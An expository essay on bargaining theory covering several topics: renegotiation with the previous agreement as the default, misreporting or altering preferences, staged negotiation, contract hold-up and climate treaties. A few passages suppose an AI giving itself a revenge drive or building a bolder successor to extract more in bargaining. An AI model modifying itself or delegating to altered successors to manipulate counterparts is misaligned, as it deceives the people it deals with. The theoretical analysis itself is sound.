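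The paper also quotes Steve Omohundro, who writes about the behaviour of advanced AI. He argues that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and let an opponent see it, so that the opponent is afraid to attack. A bargainer could make a threat credible in the same way. When the old agreement is the default, this helps only if the bargainer can take revenge while the old terms nominally hold, as workers can by striking. Party 2 may then accept less than u₂(x).

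A party might also change its preferences by mistake. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the option to modify oneself is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this no longer holds when the agent's rationality is limited. In bargaining where the previous agreement is the default, such a mistake does lasting harm. The party that came to enjoy gambling would have lost most of its share, and it could not get it back by regretting the change, because the new agreement would already be the default.

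### When the other party's preferences have drifted

The old agreement may stop being efficient once party 2's preferences change, and the proof then fails. Suppose there is one unit each of goods A and B, and each party has half of both. At first, a party with a units of A and b units of B has utility a + b, so each gets 1 and no exchange could help one party without hurting the other. Then party 2 comes to like A more, and its utility becomes 3a + b, so its holding is now worth 2 to it.

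Both can now gain if party 1 gives up some A for B. In the efficient agreements that both prefer to the default, party 1 has all of B and some amount s of A. Party 1's utility is then 1 + s, and party 2's is 3(1 − s). Party 1 gains if s is more than 0, and party 2 gains if s is less than 1/3. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, s is the midpoint, 1/6. If party 1 is honest, its utility therefore rises from 1 to 7/6, and party 2's rises from 2 to 2.5.

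Party 1 can do better by pretending that its tastes have changed in the same direction. If it reports 2a + b, it seems to be giving up something it values, and the solution gives it more of A in compensation. The table shows the outcomes of several reports when party 2 is honest. Both solutions give the same figures.

| Party 1 reports | Party 1 receives | True utility of party 1 | Utility of party 2 |
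|---|---|---|---|
| a + b (honest) | All of B, 0.167 of A | 1.167 | 2.500 |
| 2a + b | All of B, 0.292 of A | 1.292 | 2.125 |
| 2.9a + b | All of B, 0.330 of A | 1.330 | 2.009 |
| 4a + b | None of B, 0.646 of A | 0.646 | 2.063 |

The closer party 1's report comes to party 2's real preferences, the more of the gain party 1 takes. Party 1 can get at most 4/3, because any agreement worth more to it would leave party 2 with less than the 2 it already has. If party 1 overshoots and reports 4a + b, it appears to like A more than party 2 does, so it trades B for A and ends up worse off than with no trade. It therefore needs a fairly good idea of party 2's tastes, which a spouse often has.

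Party 2 can also lie about its drift. If it reports only 2a + b while party 1 is honest, party 1 gets 1/8 of A and party 2's true utility is 2.625 instead of 2.5. If both report 2a + b, neither seems to gain from a trade, and they may leave the whole surplus unused. They can still trade if they break the tie well, as in the equilibria Kıbrıs found.

Using the previous agreement as the default still limits the damage, because the parties can lie only over the surplus that the drift has created, and party 2 keeps what it had before. The opportunity to lie also passes quickly. Once the parties have agreed on an efficient exchange and party 2's tastes have settled, that exchange is the new default and the proof applies again.

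### Influencing what the other party wants

Party 1 gained 1/6 from party 2's drift without lying or changing. It would therefore have gained from causing the drift. If it had persuaded party 2 to like A twice as much as B, its utility would have risen to 1.125, and stronger persuasion could have brought it close to 1.25. A change towards B would have worked just as well, since any difference in tastes gives the parties a reason to trade.

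Trying to change party 2's tastes can't make party 1 worse off at the next round, either. As long as party 1 is honest and its own preferences stay the same, it will never have to accept less than it has now. Kosoy's amendment thus removes the incentive to change one's own preferences, but each party can still gain, and can't lose, by trying to change the other's.

The amendment creates this incentive under the Nash solution, which the final vows use, but slightly weakens it under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the default in the two-good example were that neither party has anything. The Nash solution would then give party 1 a utility of 1 however strongly party 2 came to prefer A, so party 1 would gain nothing by encouraging the preference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give party 1 a utility of 1.2 once party 2's utility was 3a + b, slightly more than the 1.167 party 1 gets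 with the previous agreement as the default.

Spouses can try to change each other's preferences for their own benefit without lying. For example, a husband who wants the garden to himself can truthfully tell his wife how much she would enjoy having a workshop. The Vow of Concord gives a couple some protection because it covers everything they do, including how they try to influence each other, so their policy could forbid such attempts. Business partners usually have less protection because they promise each other much less.

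### What swinging tastes cost

Party 2 gained from the exchange by its new preferences, but its total holding shrank from one unit, half of each good, to 5/6 of a unit, all of it A. By its old preferences, a + b, it lost 1/6. This doesn't matter much if party 2 continues to prefer A. But suppose its preferences change to a + 3b, and later back to 3a + b, while party 1's stay at a + b. Suppose also that both parties are always honest and that each agreement becomes the default for the next round.

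| Utility function of party 2 | Party 2 holds after bargaining | Utility of party 2 before and after the trade | Utility of party 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1/2 of A and 1/2 of B | No trade | 1 |
| 3a + b | 5/6 of A | 2, then 5/2 | 7/6 |
| a + 3b | 5/9 of B | 5/6, then 5/3 | 13/9 |
| 3a + b | 10/27 of A | 5/9, then 10/9 | 44/27 |

Party 2's total holding falls from 1 to 5/6, then 5/9, then 10/27. Party 2 still gains from every trade, and the trade doubles its utility in each of the last two rounds. When its preferences swing, it is left holding the good it now values less. Party 1 values both goods equally, so it can demand a large amount of that good in exchange for a smaller amount of the other. With each further swing, party 2 loses a third of its remaining holding.

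At the end, party 2's utility function is 3a + b, and its outcome is worth 10/9. If it had refused every trade and kept half of both goods, it would have had 2. The default ensures that no single round leaves party 2 worse off by its tastes in that round, but it doesn't prevent a series of rounds from leaving party 2 worse off by its final tastes.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar case called the money pump. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original fruit and less money. Party 2's preferences are consistent within each round, but it loses because they change between rounds. A partner who could influence those changes would have a reason to keep them going. If party 1 also reported party 2's tastes as its own, it could take almost the entire gain each time, and party 2's holding would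 fall to about 2/3, then 2/9, then 2/27.

The parties could avoid the repeated losses by keeping the first agreement as the default permanently. In each round party 2 would then start from half of both goods and end with 5/6 of whichever it preferred. But this would weaken the protection against lying. Even if party 2 settled on 3a + b for good, the parties would divide the same gain over the first agreement in every round, and party 1 could falsely report 2a + b each time. With the latest agreement as the default, party 1 can gain from that lie only in the round after a drift. So a permanent default seems better when preferences go back and forth, and the latest agreement seems better when they change only once.

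### Successors and altered agents

A party can send somebody else to bargain instead of changing its own preferences. The cautious party in the √x example could delegate to a bolder negotiator, who would get half of the good instead of a third. An AI could build a successor for the same purpose.

The problem came up in a discussion of a proposal in *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) to accept an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose a fair deal would be worth $10 to each side, and one side instead proposes a deal worth $15 to itself and $4 to the other. If the other side accepts with a probability just below 2/3, the proposer expects slightly less than $10 and would have done better to propose the fair deal. But calculating that probability requires knowing what the deal is worth to the proposer.

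One commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that a successor, or an agent that has modified itself, raises much the same difficulty as a liar. He proposed bargaining with a successor as if it had its creator's utility function, and with a modified agent as if it still had its original one. He thought that how to do this when unsure what modifications have taken place was an important open problem. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a case in which AIs can read each other's entire history, including that of their predecessors. Shlomi expected existing bargaining theory to be enough in that case, provided the agents try to bargain well.

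Shlomi's remedy removes any gain from altering one's preferences, even when the default is no deal, but it treats honest drift the same way. In the two-good example, party 1 would have to bargain with party 2 as if party 2 still valued both goods equally. The parties would then see no reason to trade and would lose an exchange worth 1/6 to party 1 and 1/2 to party 2. To avoid this, they would have to find out why party 2's preferences had changed, which an audit of honest reports can't show. The previous-agreement default does not depend on the reason. If the old agreement is efficient and party 2's preferences are unchanged, party 1 gains nothing by its own standards from sending a bolder successor. The parties can still trade when someone's tastes have really drifted.

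The couple could also account for manipulation in the rule itself. They would work out how each partner would want to change their preferences, apply the bargaining solution to those changed preferences, and adopt the result, so neither needs to make the change. If they are dividing a single good and have concave utility functions, both would want linear ones, so the rule gives each partner half, regardless of their attitude to risk. The rule is much harder to apply with several goods, because the changes one partner would want depend on the changes the other would make.

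No rule of this kind is likely to solve the problem completely. Shlomi cites a general theorem that a solution can avoid rewarding dishonesty only if it is a lottery over rules that either let one party decide everything or restrict the choice to two outcomes. This largely supports Armstrong's suspicion about coin tosses. It also means that if parties may report any preferences they like, an efficient solution that never leaves anyone worse off than under the previous agreement must sometimes reward lying.

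### What the proof assumes

The no-gain proof depends on four assumptions, and ordinary life will often break them:

- **The old agreement is efficient.** If it wastes something, the parties can bargain over the waste and gain by lying about it, as party 1 could in the tea and coffee example.
- **The options are the same as before.** Suppose the income in the √x example grows by half after the parties have agreed on 1/3 and 2/3. They now have another 1/2 to divide. Under the Nash solution, party 1 gets 0.234 of it by being honest and 0.25 by reporting a linear utility. The lie gains it much less than it would if the parties bargained over the whole 1.5 with nothing to fall back on, when it would raise party 1's share from 0.5 to 0.75.
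- **The other side stays fixed.** Party 2 must have the same preferences as before and report them honestly. Over a long marriage, both spouses will probably change.
- **Nobody looks ahead.** The proof takes the existing agreement as given. The amendment doesn't prevent lying in the first round, when the default is still not marrying, and it preserves whatever the lie achieves. People who foresee that today's agreement will be tomorrow's default, as legislators often do, have more reason to fight over it.

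## A negotiation carried out in stages

If each agreement becomes the default for the next, an early agreement can affect every later one. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) gives as examples labour contracts signed every year and peace talks that settle territory and economic issues one after the other. The parties may reach a different outcome than if they had settled everything at once, even if nobody lies and preferences stay the same.

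### A field leased before or after irrigation

Suppose two farmers can lease a field together, and neither gets any of it if they fail to agree. Each cares only about income, and the whole field would earn either of them 1. If x is the first farmer's income and y the second's, they can agree on any incomes with x + y ≤ 1. Later, the landlord offers to irrigate the field if both farmers sign. Irrigation would double what the first farmer earns from vegetables but would not change what the second earns from grain, so the limit would become x + 2y ≤ 2.

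If the offer is already open when the farmers first bargain, the Nash solution maximises xy, which divides the field equally and gives incomes of (1, 0.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same, because each farmer then gets half of the most he could have had.

Now suppose they signed a lease for half the field each before the offer came. Their default is (0.5, 0.5), and the second farmer won't sign for water that only helps his neighbour. From this default, the first farmer could gain at most 0.5 and the second at most 0.25. Both solutions give each farmer half of his maximum gain, so the first farmer gives the second an eighth of the field in return for his signature.

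| Solution | Incomes if they bargain once | Incomes if they already have a lease |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.625) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.625) |
| Equal gains (egalitarian) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |

Under the first two solutions, a lease that guarantees incomes of d₁ and d₂ leads to a final income for the first farmer of

1 + ½(d₁ − 2d₂)

The lease therefore makes a difference unless it gives the first farmer exactly twice as much as the second. Any other lease helps one of them at the other's expense. If they both foresee the irrigation, the first farmer will want to wait and the second will want to sign early.

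Canidio and Karle (2015) argue in *The Structure of Negotiations* that if interim agreements affect the final outcome, rational parties have opposite preferences about which one to sign, so bargaining over them amounts to bargaining over the final outcome. In practice, negotiators do argue over the order of business. The Colombian government and the FARC rebels needed a preliminary, secret round of talks to decide how to structure their peace negotiation. The Doha round of trade talks had a rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which stops a deal on one subject from becoming the default for the others.

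### Kalai's condition

In 1977, Ehud Kalai proposed that a solution should give the same result whether or not the parties stop on the way. His condition, called step-by-step negotiations, applies to any two feasible sets S and T with the same default d, where T contains everything in S. If F(S, d) is the agreement that the solution picks, the condition is

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d))

Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* that the parties can first solve the smaller problem and then use its solution as the default for the larger one.

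Kalai used this condition to single out the proportional solutions. A proportional solution raises both parties' utilities from the default in a fixed ratio, such as 1:1 or 2:1, until they reach the edge of the feasible set. The egalitarian solution uses the ratio 1:1. Proportional solutions satisfy the condition because parties who stop at the edge of S and later continue in the same direction reach the same point on the edge of T as they would have without stopping.

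The harder part is to show that nothing else passes. A simplified version of Rachmilevitch's proof goes as follows, for a solution that is efficient, never leaves anyone below the default and ignores outcomes that would:

1. Set the default at zero and let the parties divide a total utility of 1. Call the result (p₁, p₂), and suppose both numbers are positive.
2. If the total is 2, they can divide the first 1 and then the second. The second problem is the same as the first with a higher starting point, so they get (p₁, p₂) again. By repeating this and allowing for fractions, we find that they divide every total in the same ratio.
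3. Now take any other feasible set, and let (rp₁, rp₂) be the furthest point in it that has this ratio. Suppose the solution gave party 1 less than rp₁. There would be a slightly smaller number q such that qp₁ was still more than party 1 got.
4. Let the parties begin with a small problem in which party 1 can have up to qp₁ and party 2 up to qp₂, with no conflict between them. An efficient solution gives both their maximum. This becomes the default, and party 1 can't end up with less.
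5. By Kalai's condition, the first stage can't change the final outcome, so party 1 must get at least qp₁ after all. The same argument applies to party 2. Both therefore get at least their part of (rp₁, rp₂), and since that point is on the edge, they get exactly that.

The condition is very demanding because, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, it requires the final agreement to be the same whatever the parties discuss first. It also applies to pairs of problems whose only connection is that one set of utilities lies inside the other. Rachmilevitch accepts this as a legitimate criticism of all such conditions.

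He gives a more practical reason to care about stages. Suppose the farmers don't yet know whether the landlord will offer irrigation, and they want a contract to protect them if their talks collapse in the meantime. They will sign it more readily if it is neutral, meaning that it can't affect the final outcome. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a contract is neutral without irrigation only if it gives both farmers the same income, and neutral with irrigation only if it gives the first farmer twice as much, so no contract that gives them anything is neutral in both cases. If the farmers instead split the gains equally, a contract giving each 0.4 would be neutral in either case. Rachmilevitch proved that, under three mild conditions, the proportional solutions are the only ones that always allow a contract that is neutral in both cases.

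Kalai's theorem applies when the options grow and preferences stay the same. It doesn't show that equal gains would protect a party whose preferences keep swinging, like the one in the last section that lost a third of its holding with every swing.

### Raiffa's procedure and very small steps

The idea of a moving default is older than Kalai's condition. In the early 1950s, Howard Raiffa described a procedure that approaches an agreement in steps. At each step, the parties find the best outcome for party 1 that leaves party 2 at the current default, and the best outcome for party 2 that leaves party 1 at the current default. The midpoint between these two outcomes, which a coin toss could produce, becomes the new default. They repeat this until there is nothing left to gain.

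In the √x example, where neither party has anything at first, the successive steps give utilities of (0.5, 0.5), (0.604, 0.625) and (0.608, 0.630), and later steps hardly change them. Party 1's final share is about 0.370, between the Nash share of 0.333 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.382. In the field example, the first midpoint is already efficient, so Raiffa's procedure gives the same incomes as the other two solutions, including the lower income for the first farmer if there is already a lease.

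Raiffa's solution is therefore not independent of stages in Kalai's sense. In *An axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa solution*, Trockel shows that it is the only one that satisfies a weaker version of Kalai's condition and three standard conditions. In Chatterjee and Chaturvedi's model (2024, *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements*), parties who can make interim agreements follow a path like Raiffa's, and the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the frictions in bargaining disappear.

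O'Neill and colleagues study bargaining in which the set of options grows gradually and the parties make a new agreement after each small addition. They find that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions follow the same path. At every point, the ratio of the parties' gains equals the rate at which they could currently exchange one party's utility for the other's. The path depends only on how each party ranks the outcomes, not on their attitudes to risk, because any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over a small enough range.

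Negotiating in stages makes a difference to the cautious party in the √x example. Suppose the good arrives in equal instalments, and the parties divide each one by the Nash solution, with everything they have already received as the disagreement point.

| Number of instalments | Party 1's total share if honest | Gain from reporting a linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.107 |
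| 4 | 0.435 | 0.065 |
| Very many | Close to 0.5 | Close to 0 |

The earlier instalments work like the guaranteed quarter in the previous examples, so frequent small agreements reduce the reward for pretending to be bold. This doesn't require comparing the two parties' utilities. Choosing the order is still an advantage, because O'Neill and colleagues require consistency only along a given agenda, and a different agenda can lead to a different final agreement.

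Canidio and Karle argue that dividing a negotiation into stages may also change what people want. They assume that buyers pay most attention to whatever varies most among their options. If buyer and seller first agree on a maximum price, very high prices are no longer possible, so the buyer worries less about price and accepts a higher one than in a single round. This result is theoretical, but it means an interim agreement could cause preference drift as well as set the default.

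### The price of equal gains

If the parties gain equally, the order doesn't matter, but they need a common unit for their utilities. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012), notes that the egalitarian solution gives utilities a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. The farmers can compare incomes, but a couple deciding where to live has no such unit. Kosoy said in the discussion of her vows that there was no easy way to convert one spouse's utility into the other's.

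Even if a couple agree on a scale at their wedding, they need a new one when their preferences change. In the last section's example, each party has half of both goods. Suppose party 2 comes to value A three times as much as B. The functions 3a + b and a + b/3 describe this taste equally well, because they differ only in scale. But the egalitarian solution gives party 1 a quarter of A under the first function and a sixth under the second. Party 2 therefore gains by reporting small numbers, as if it valued both goods little. If it reports a third of a + b/3, party 1's share of A falls to a twelfth.

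A lie about scale is harder to detect than a lie about tastes or risk, because no choice party 2 makes could contradict it. When the previous agreement is the default, the proof that lying brings no gain also applies to lies about scale, so they benefit the liar only after changes in preferences have created a new surplus. Staged bargaining with equal gains seems to suit business partners who care mainly about money better than it suits a married couple.

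### Kosoy's choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

Kosoy first chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because its monotonicity condition, which concerns added options, seemed more natural to her than Nash's condition about disappearing options. Suppose a couple can choose an outcome worth 1 to either spouse and 0 to the other, or one worth 0.75 to both, and never marrying is worth 0 to each. The Nash solution picks (0.75, 0.75). If a new option appears that is worth 1 to the first spouse and 0.7 to the second, the Nash solution switches to it, so the second spouse loses from an opportunity that could have made both better off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead uses a lottery that gives each spouse about 0.77 on average.

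One commenter pointed out that this advantage disappears once outcomes worse than the default are included. Suppose the only agreements give the parties utilities of (−1, 2) and (1, 1), lotteries between them are allowed, and the default is (0, 0). Party 2 can get at most 1.5 without pushing party 1 below its default, and the solution gives (0.75, 1.125). If party 1 comes to dislike the first agreement less, so that it gives utilities of (0, 2), party 2's largest possible gain rises to 2 and party 1's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.667.

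Party 2's best payoff over the whole set of agreements stayed at 2, and the only change was an improvement for party 1. Yet party 1 ends up worse off than if it had continued to hate that agreement. Kosoy replied that Kalai and Smorodinsky had explicitly set aside outcomes worse than the default, but she agreed that monotonicity doesn't really hold once those outcomes are included. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that measures the largest gains over all outcomes. That variant would avoid this loss, but it is the one that Armstrong's liar exploits.

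Kosoy moved towards the Nash solution because of the problem of mistakes. Nash's condition, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires an agreement to stay the same when other options disappear. Suppose the farmers bargained once, with irrigation on offer, and agreed on (1, 0.5). Through carelessness they then lose part of the water supply, so the first farmer can no longer earn more than 1. The agreement is still possible, and the Nash solution keeps it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes to (2/3, 2/3), because the first farmer's maximum has halved. The second farmer would gain from this change, and so would have a reason to cause the loss deliberately.

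A couple's policy covers decades, and they will make mistakes. Under the Nash solution with a fixed default, they always compare policies by the product of their expected gains, so after a mistake they can choose the remaining policy with the highest product. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the measure itself changes as options disappear, because it depends on the largest gains still possible. The couple could keep using the original maximums, but Kosoy thought this workaround made the solution look more like a hack.

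Her preference for Nash looks even stronger if the previous agreement is the default. In the example with the new option, the second spouse would start from 0.75 and could refuse 0.7, so both solutions would give about (0.79, 0.76). If the couple use this default for new opportunities as well as for changed preferences, nobody loses when options are added. That guarantee was the main attraction of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Independence of irrelevant alternatives still helps with mistakes between renegotiations, but it can't make the Nash solution independent of stages, because each new agreement changes the default from which the couple measure their gains.

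## A contract renegotiated after investment

In the examples so far, people changed their utility functions at no cost, either to do better in bargaining or because their tastes drifted. An investment also changes the investor's own payoff function, but it costs something and can increase the total that the parties have to share. A buyer who trains his staff to use a supplier's machine will value that machine more afterwards. He wants money both before and after the training, so we don't need to choose between his old and new preferences to judge the change. But a default can still do harm by discouraging useful training or encouraging too much of it. Ideally, his gain from a little more training should equal the combined gain to him and the supplier.

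### The hold-up problem

Suppose a buyer values one unit of a good at 10 + e, where e is the size of an investment he makes beforehand at a cost of e²/2. The good costs the seller 4 to produce, so trade is always efficient. The total gain is 6 + e − e²/2, which reaches its maximum of 6.5 at e = 1.

If they have no contract and split the gains from trade equally once he has invested, the buyer ends up with

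½(6 + e) − e²/2

The buyer's payoff is largest at e = 1/2, because he pays the whole cost of investing and gets only half of the return. If he invested the efficient amount, he would get 3, the same as if he invested nothing, and the seller would get the whole net gain. With e = 1/2 he gets 3.125, and their combined payoff is 6.375 instead of 6.5.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. The seller can refuse to trade until the buyer gives up half of the return on an investment he has already paid for. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, mention two classic examples: the special dies Fisher Body used to stamp car bodies for General Motors, and power stations next to coal mines. Such assets are worth much less outside the relationship. The parties can't solve the problem by writing the investment into the contract if a court couldn't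 check it, and a court would struggle to check, for example, how well somebody trained his staff.

### Averaging two returns

Suppose instead that the parties sign a contract before the buyer invests. The seller will deliver a quantity q₀ for a payment P, and these terms hold unless both agree to change them. The buyer's value for a quantity q is V(q, e), and the seller's cost is C(q). After the investment, they renegotiate to the efficient quantity q* and split the surplus equally. Before subtracting the cost of investing, the buyer gets his default plus half the surplus:

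V(q₀, e) − P + ½[V(q*, e) − C(q*) − V(q₀, e) + C(q₀)]

Half of V(q₀, e) cancels out, and P and C(q₀) don't depend on e. A small change in e may also change q*, but this makes no difference at the margin because q* already maximises V − C. The buyer's return on a little more investment is therefore

½ × (return at the default quantity) + ½ × (return at the efficient quantity)

If he gets a share k of the surplus instead of half, the weights are 1 − k on the default quantity and k on the efficient one.

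With no trade as the default, the two returns are 0 and 1, so the buyer invests 1/2. With a contract for delivery of one unit, both returns are 1, so he invests the efficient amount. The old agreement is still efficient, so, as in the no-gain proof for the couple, the buyer can't use the investment to take anything from the seller. But he keeps everything the investment adds.

### When trade may turn out to be wasteful

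A contract for delivery can also make the buyer invest too much. Suppose the seller's cost will be 4 with probability p and 20 otherwise, and nobody knows which when the buyer invests. If the cost is 20, they shouldn't trade. The investment is then useless, so the efficient amount is e = p.

With full delivery as the default, a seller whose cost turns out to be 20 must pay the buyer to release her from the contract. The more he has invested, the more delivery would be worth to him and the more she has to pay, even though the good never gets made. His return at the default is always 1, while his return at the efficient quantity is p on average, so he invests (1 + p)/2. If the contract is for a fraction q₀ of a unit, he invests (q₀ + p)/2. A default quantity of p therefore gives him the right incentive. The table shows the results for p = 0.6.

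| Default quantity | Investment | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3.735 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.780 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.760 |

Edlin and Reichelstein describe this as balancing a "holdup tax" against a "breach subsidy". With a default of 0.6, the parties increase the quantity to 1 when the cost is low, which happens 60% of the time, and the buyer gives up half of the return on the extra 0.4. This reduces his return by 0.12 on average. When the cost is high, which happens 40% of the time, they cancel the order, and he still collects half of the return on the 0.6 of a unit that he will never use. This adds 0.12 on average.

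They proved that some default quantity gives a single investor the right incentive under a wide range of bargaining procedures, as long as neither party gains less when the surplus is larger. If the parties always split the surplus in the same proportion, the right quantity doesn't depend on that proportion, because when the default return equals the expected efficient return, every weighted average of the two is the same. A buyer and seller who each expect to be the tougher negotiator can therefore still agree on the contract.

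Steven Shavell and William Rogerson had earlier suggested that the usual legal remedies for breach of contract lead to overinvestment. In Rogerson's model, though, the parties trade one unit or nothing. With a contract for one unit, they never want to trade more than the contract requires, so there is no holdup tax to balance the subsidy. Edlin and Reichelstein point out that a contract for half a table could be sensible even if nobody would ever want half a table. If a court wouldn't enforce that, the contract could require delivery only if some event with the right probability occurs, provided a court can check whether it did. The event need not be related to the seller's costs. With p = 0.6, the parties could roll a ten-sided die after the buyer has invested and make delivery due if it shows six or less.

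The same default can work for two investors. If the seller can also invest, reducing her cost per unit by s at a cost of s²/2, she also invests (q₀ + p)/2 under the formula. Edlin and Reichelstein showed more generally that both parties invest efficiently if the default is the average quantity they would trade after investing efficiently. The result requires a constant split of the surplus and what they call separability, which means that an investment is worth the same amount on every unit traded, whatever the quantity or circumstances. An investment that saved money only on large orders would violate separability. The condition may be a fair approximation when the parties know little in advance about their costs and values.

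### What a court would enforce

When the parties have signed a contract, the prospect of a lawsuit holds them to the old terms while they negotiate. The calculations above assume specific performance, meaning the court orders the parties to do what the contract says. The court then has to observe only delivery and payment, but it acts only if one of the parties sues.

With p = 0.6 and a price of 7 per unit, the buyer would insist on delivery even when the seller's cost is 20, since the good is worth at least 10 to him. At a price of 12, neither party would want to trade when the cost is 20, so neither would sue. The contract would lapse in practice only when the cost is 20, and with a default quantity of 0.6 the buyer would invest only 0.48. Edlin and Reichelstein recommend setting the price high enough or low enough that one party would always enforce the contract. An up-front payment can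 then divide the gains however the parties like.

Courts more often award expectation damages, which let either party break the contract by paying the other what performance would have earned them. At a price of 7, the seller now breaks the contract when her cost is 20, and the buyer collects the full return on the default quantity instead of half. To stop him from overinvesting, the parties must lower that quantity to p/(2 − p), which is about 0.43 when p is 0.6.

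If the seller also invests, this default is too low for her. She gets no subsidy when she breaks the contract, so nothing makes up for what she loses when they bargain over extra units. She invests efficiently only if the contract already covers all the units they might trade, which means a default quantity of 1, so no single quantity suits them both. Edlin and Reichelstein proved that with expectation damages, no fixed-price contract gives both sides the right incentive when value and cost rise in proportion to quantity, as they do here. They took this as support for granting specific performance in more commercial cases.

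Expectation damages work well when the only investor is also the party who breaks the contract. In *Cadillac Contracts and Up-Front Payments*, Edlin (1996) proposes a contract for a very high quantity or quality, with a payment in advance. A seller who has promised far more than she will ever want to deliver will always break the contract to some extent and compensate the buyer. She then keeps the rest of the gain, including the whole return on her investment. The drawback is that the buyer may have to pay a large sum in advance to a seller who could not deliver all she owes and may not have the money for damages.

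### Giving one party the whole surplus

Several other solutions avoid splitting the surplus. In 1988, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied fixed-price contracts that the parties renegotiate by a given procedure. Their paper is better known for showing how hold-up leads to underinvestment, but it also shows when such contracts are efficient. That result depends on a bargaining procedure in which a party with a strong enough fallback gets exactly what the fallback is worth. Edlin and Reichelstein explain that a high penalty for breach puts one party in this position, so the other gets the entire surplus from renegotiation.

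Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey (1994) let the parties design the renegotiation and make it part of the contract. Tai-Yeong Chung had done the same in 1991 with a simpler procedure, in which the seller may make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the averaging formula, a seller who gets the whole surplus puts all the weight on the efficient quantity, so she invests efficiently whatever the default is. The buyer puts all the weight on the default, so the parties can set it to make him invest efficiently without affecting her investment. This removes the need for separability.

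Chung's procedure works only if both parties believe that the old contract will be final once the buyer rejects the offer. A court that orders delivery of five units when seven would be efficient won't normally stop the parties from trading another two, so a buyer who expects further talks will hold out for a share of the gain. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey use a longer bargaining procedure, but they also rule out renegotiation after a court order. Edlin and Reichelstein doubt that courts would enforce the penalties this procedure needs. They model bargaining as a series of alternating offers with a small risk of breakdown after each refusal, which gives each side close to half of the gain. That seems the more natural assumption for an ordinary contract, although the parties must then rely on separability if both invest.

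### Investments that help the other side

So far, each investment has directly benefited only the investor. Suppose the seller instead spends e²/2 on improving the quality of the good, which raises the buyer's value to 10 + e and leaves her own cost at 4. As before, trade is always efficient. With no contract, she gets half of the improvement and invests 1/2. With a contract for delivery at a fixed price, the buyer gets all of it and she invests nothing. With a default quantity of half a unit, she invests 1/4. Her return is half the total return at the efficient quantity, minus half of what the buyer would gain from the investment at the default quantity. Any default that includes trade therefore reduces her incentive to invest, because the investment would raise the buyer's payoff if talks failed.

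Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call an investment cooperative if it benefits the other party and selfish if it benefits the investor. If an investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they do no better with any contract than without one.

Contracts are useless here because the parties can renegotiate them. Suppose the contract lets the buyer take the good for 11 or walk away. If these terms were final, the seller would invest 1, because the buyer would refuse anything worth less than 11 to him. But if they can renegotiate, the buyer refuses even the improved good, bargains from a default of no trade, and buys it for 7.5. The seller foresees this and invests only 1/2.

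Vercammen found an exception. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, which has agricultural markets in view, contracts can regain their value depending on what the buyer and seller each know. Many real investments are also partly selfish. Goeller and Stremitzer call them hybrid. Suppose the seller's investment adds e to the joint value of each unit traded, and a fraction b of this goes to the buyer as better quality while the rest lowers her own cost. If trade is efficient with probability p, she invests the right amount when the default quantity is

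p / (1 − 2b)

With p = 0.6, the contract should be for 0.6 of a unit if the seller gets the entire benefit, 0.75 if a tenth goes to the buyer, and a whole unit if a fifth does. The larger default compensates for the share of the benefit she can't keep. Once half or more goes to the buyer, no default quantity is better than having no contract. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) reports a similar finding by Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston from 2002, that the best default quantity rises with the benefit an investment brings to others.

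### Climate treaties

The same problem affects countries that negotiate limits on their emissions. In *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, Harstad (2010) studies countries that use energy, suffer from everyone's emissions and can invest in clean technology. He published a later version in 2012 as *Climate Contracts*. In his model, a treaty can limit emissions but can't prescribe investment. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 similarly limited emissions without prescribing investment. Investments in the basic model are selfish, in that a country's wind turbines provide energy only to that country. But the turbines also make it cheaper for the country to emit less, and the other countries know this.

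If countries build their turbines first and then negotiate, with no treaty if the talks fail, they agree on limits that give every country the same amount of energy. A country with more turbines therefore gets a lower emissions limit. Harstad quotes a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions said that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy.

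In Harstad's analysis, expecting such talks can even make countries invest less than they would if they never expected a treaty. They expect the talks to reduce emissions anyway, so they see less need for clean energy. This lower investment can leave every country worse off than with no treaty, which is more likely when there are many countries and the technology lasts a long time. By the time the countries meet, though, the investments are already in place, and every country gains from an agreement.

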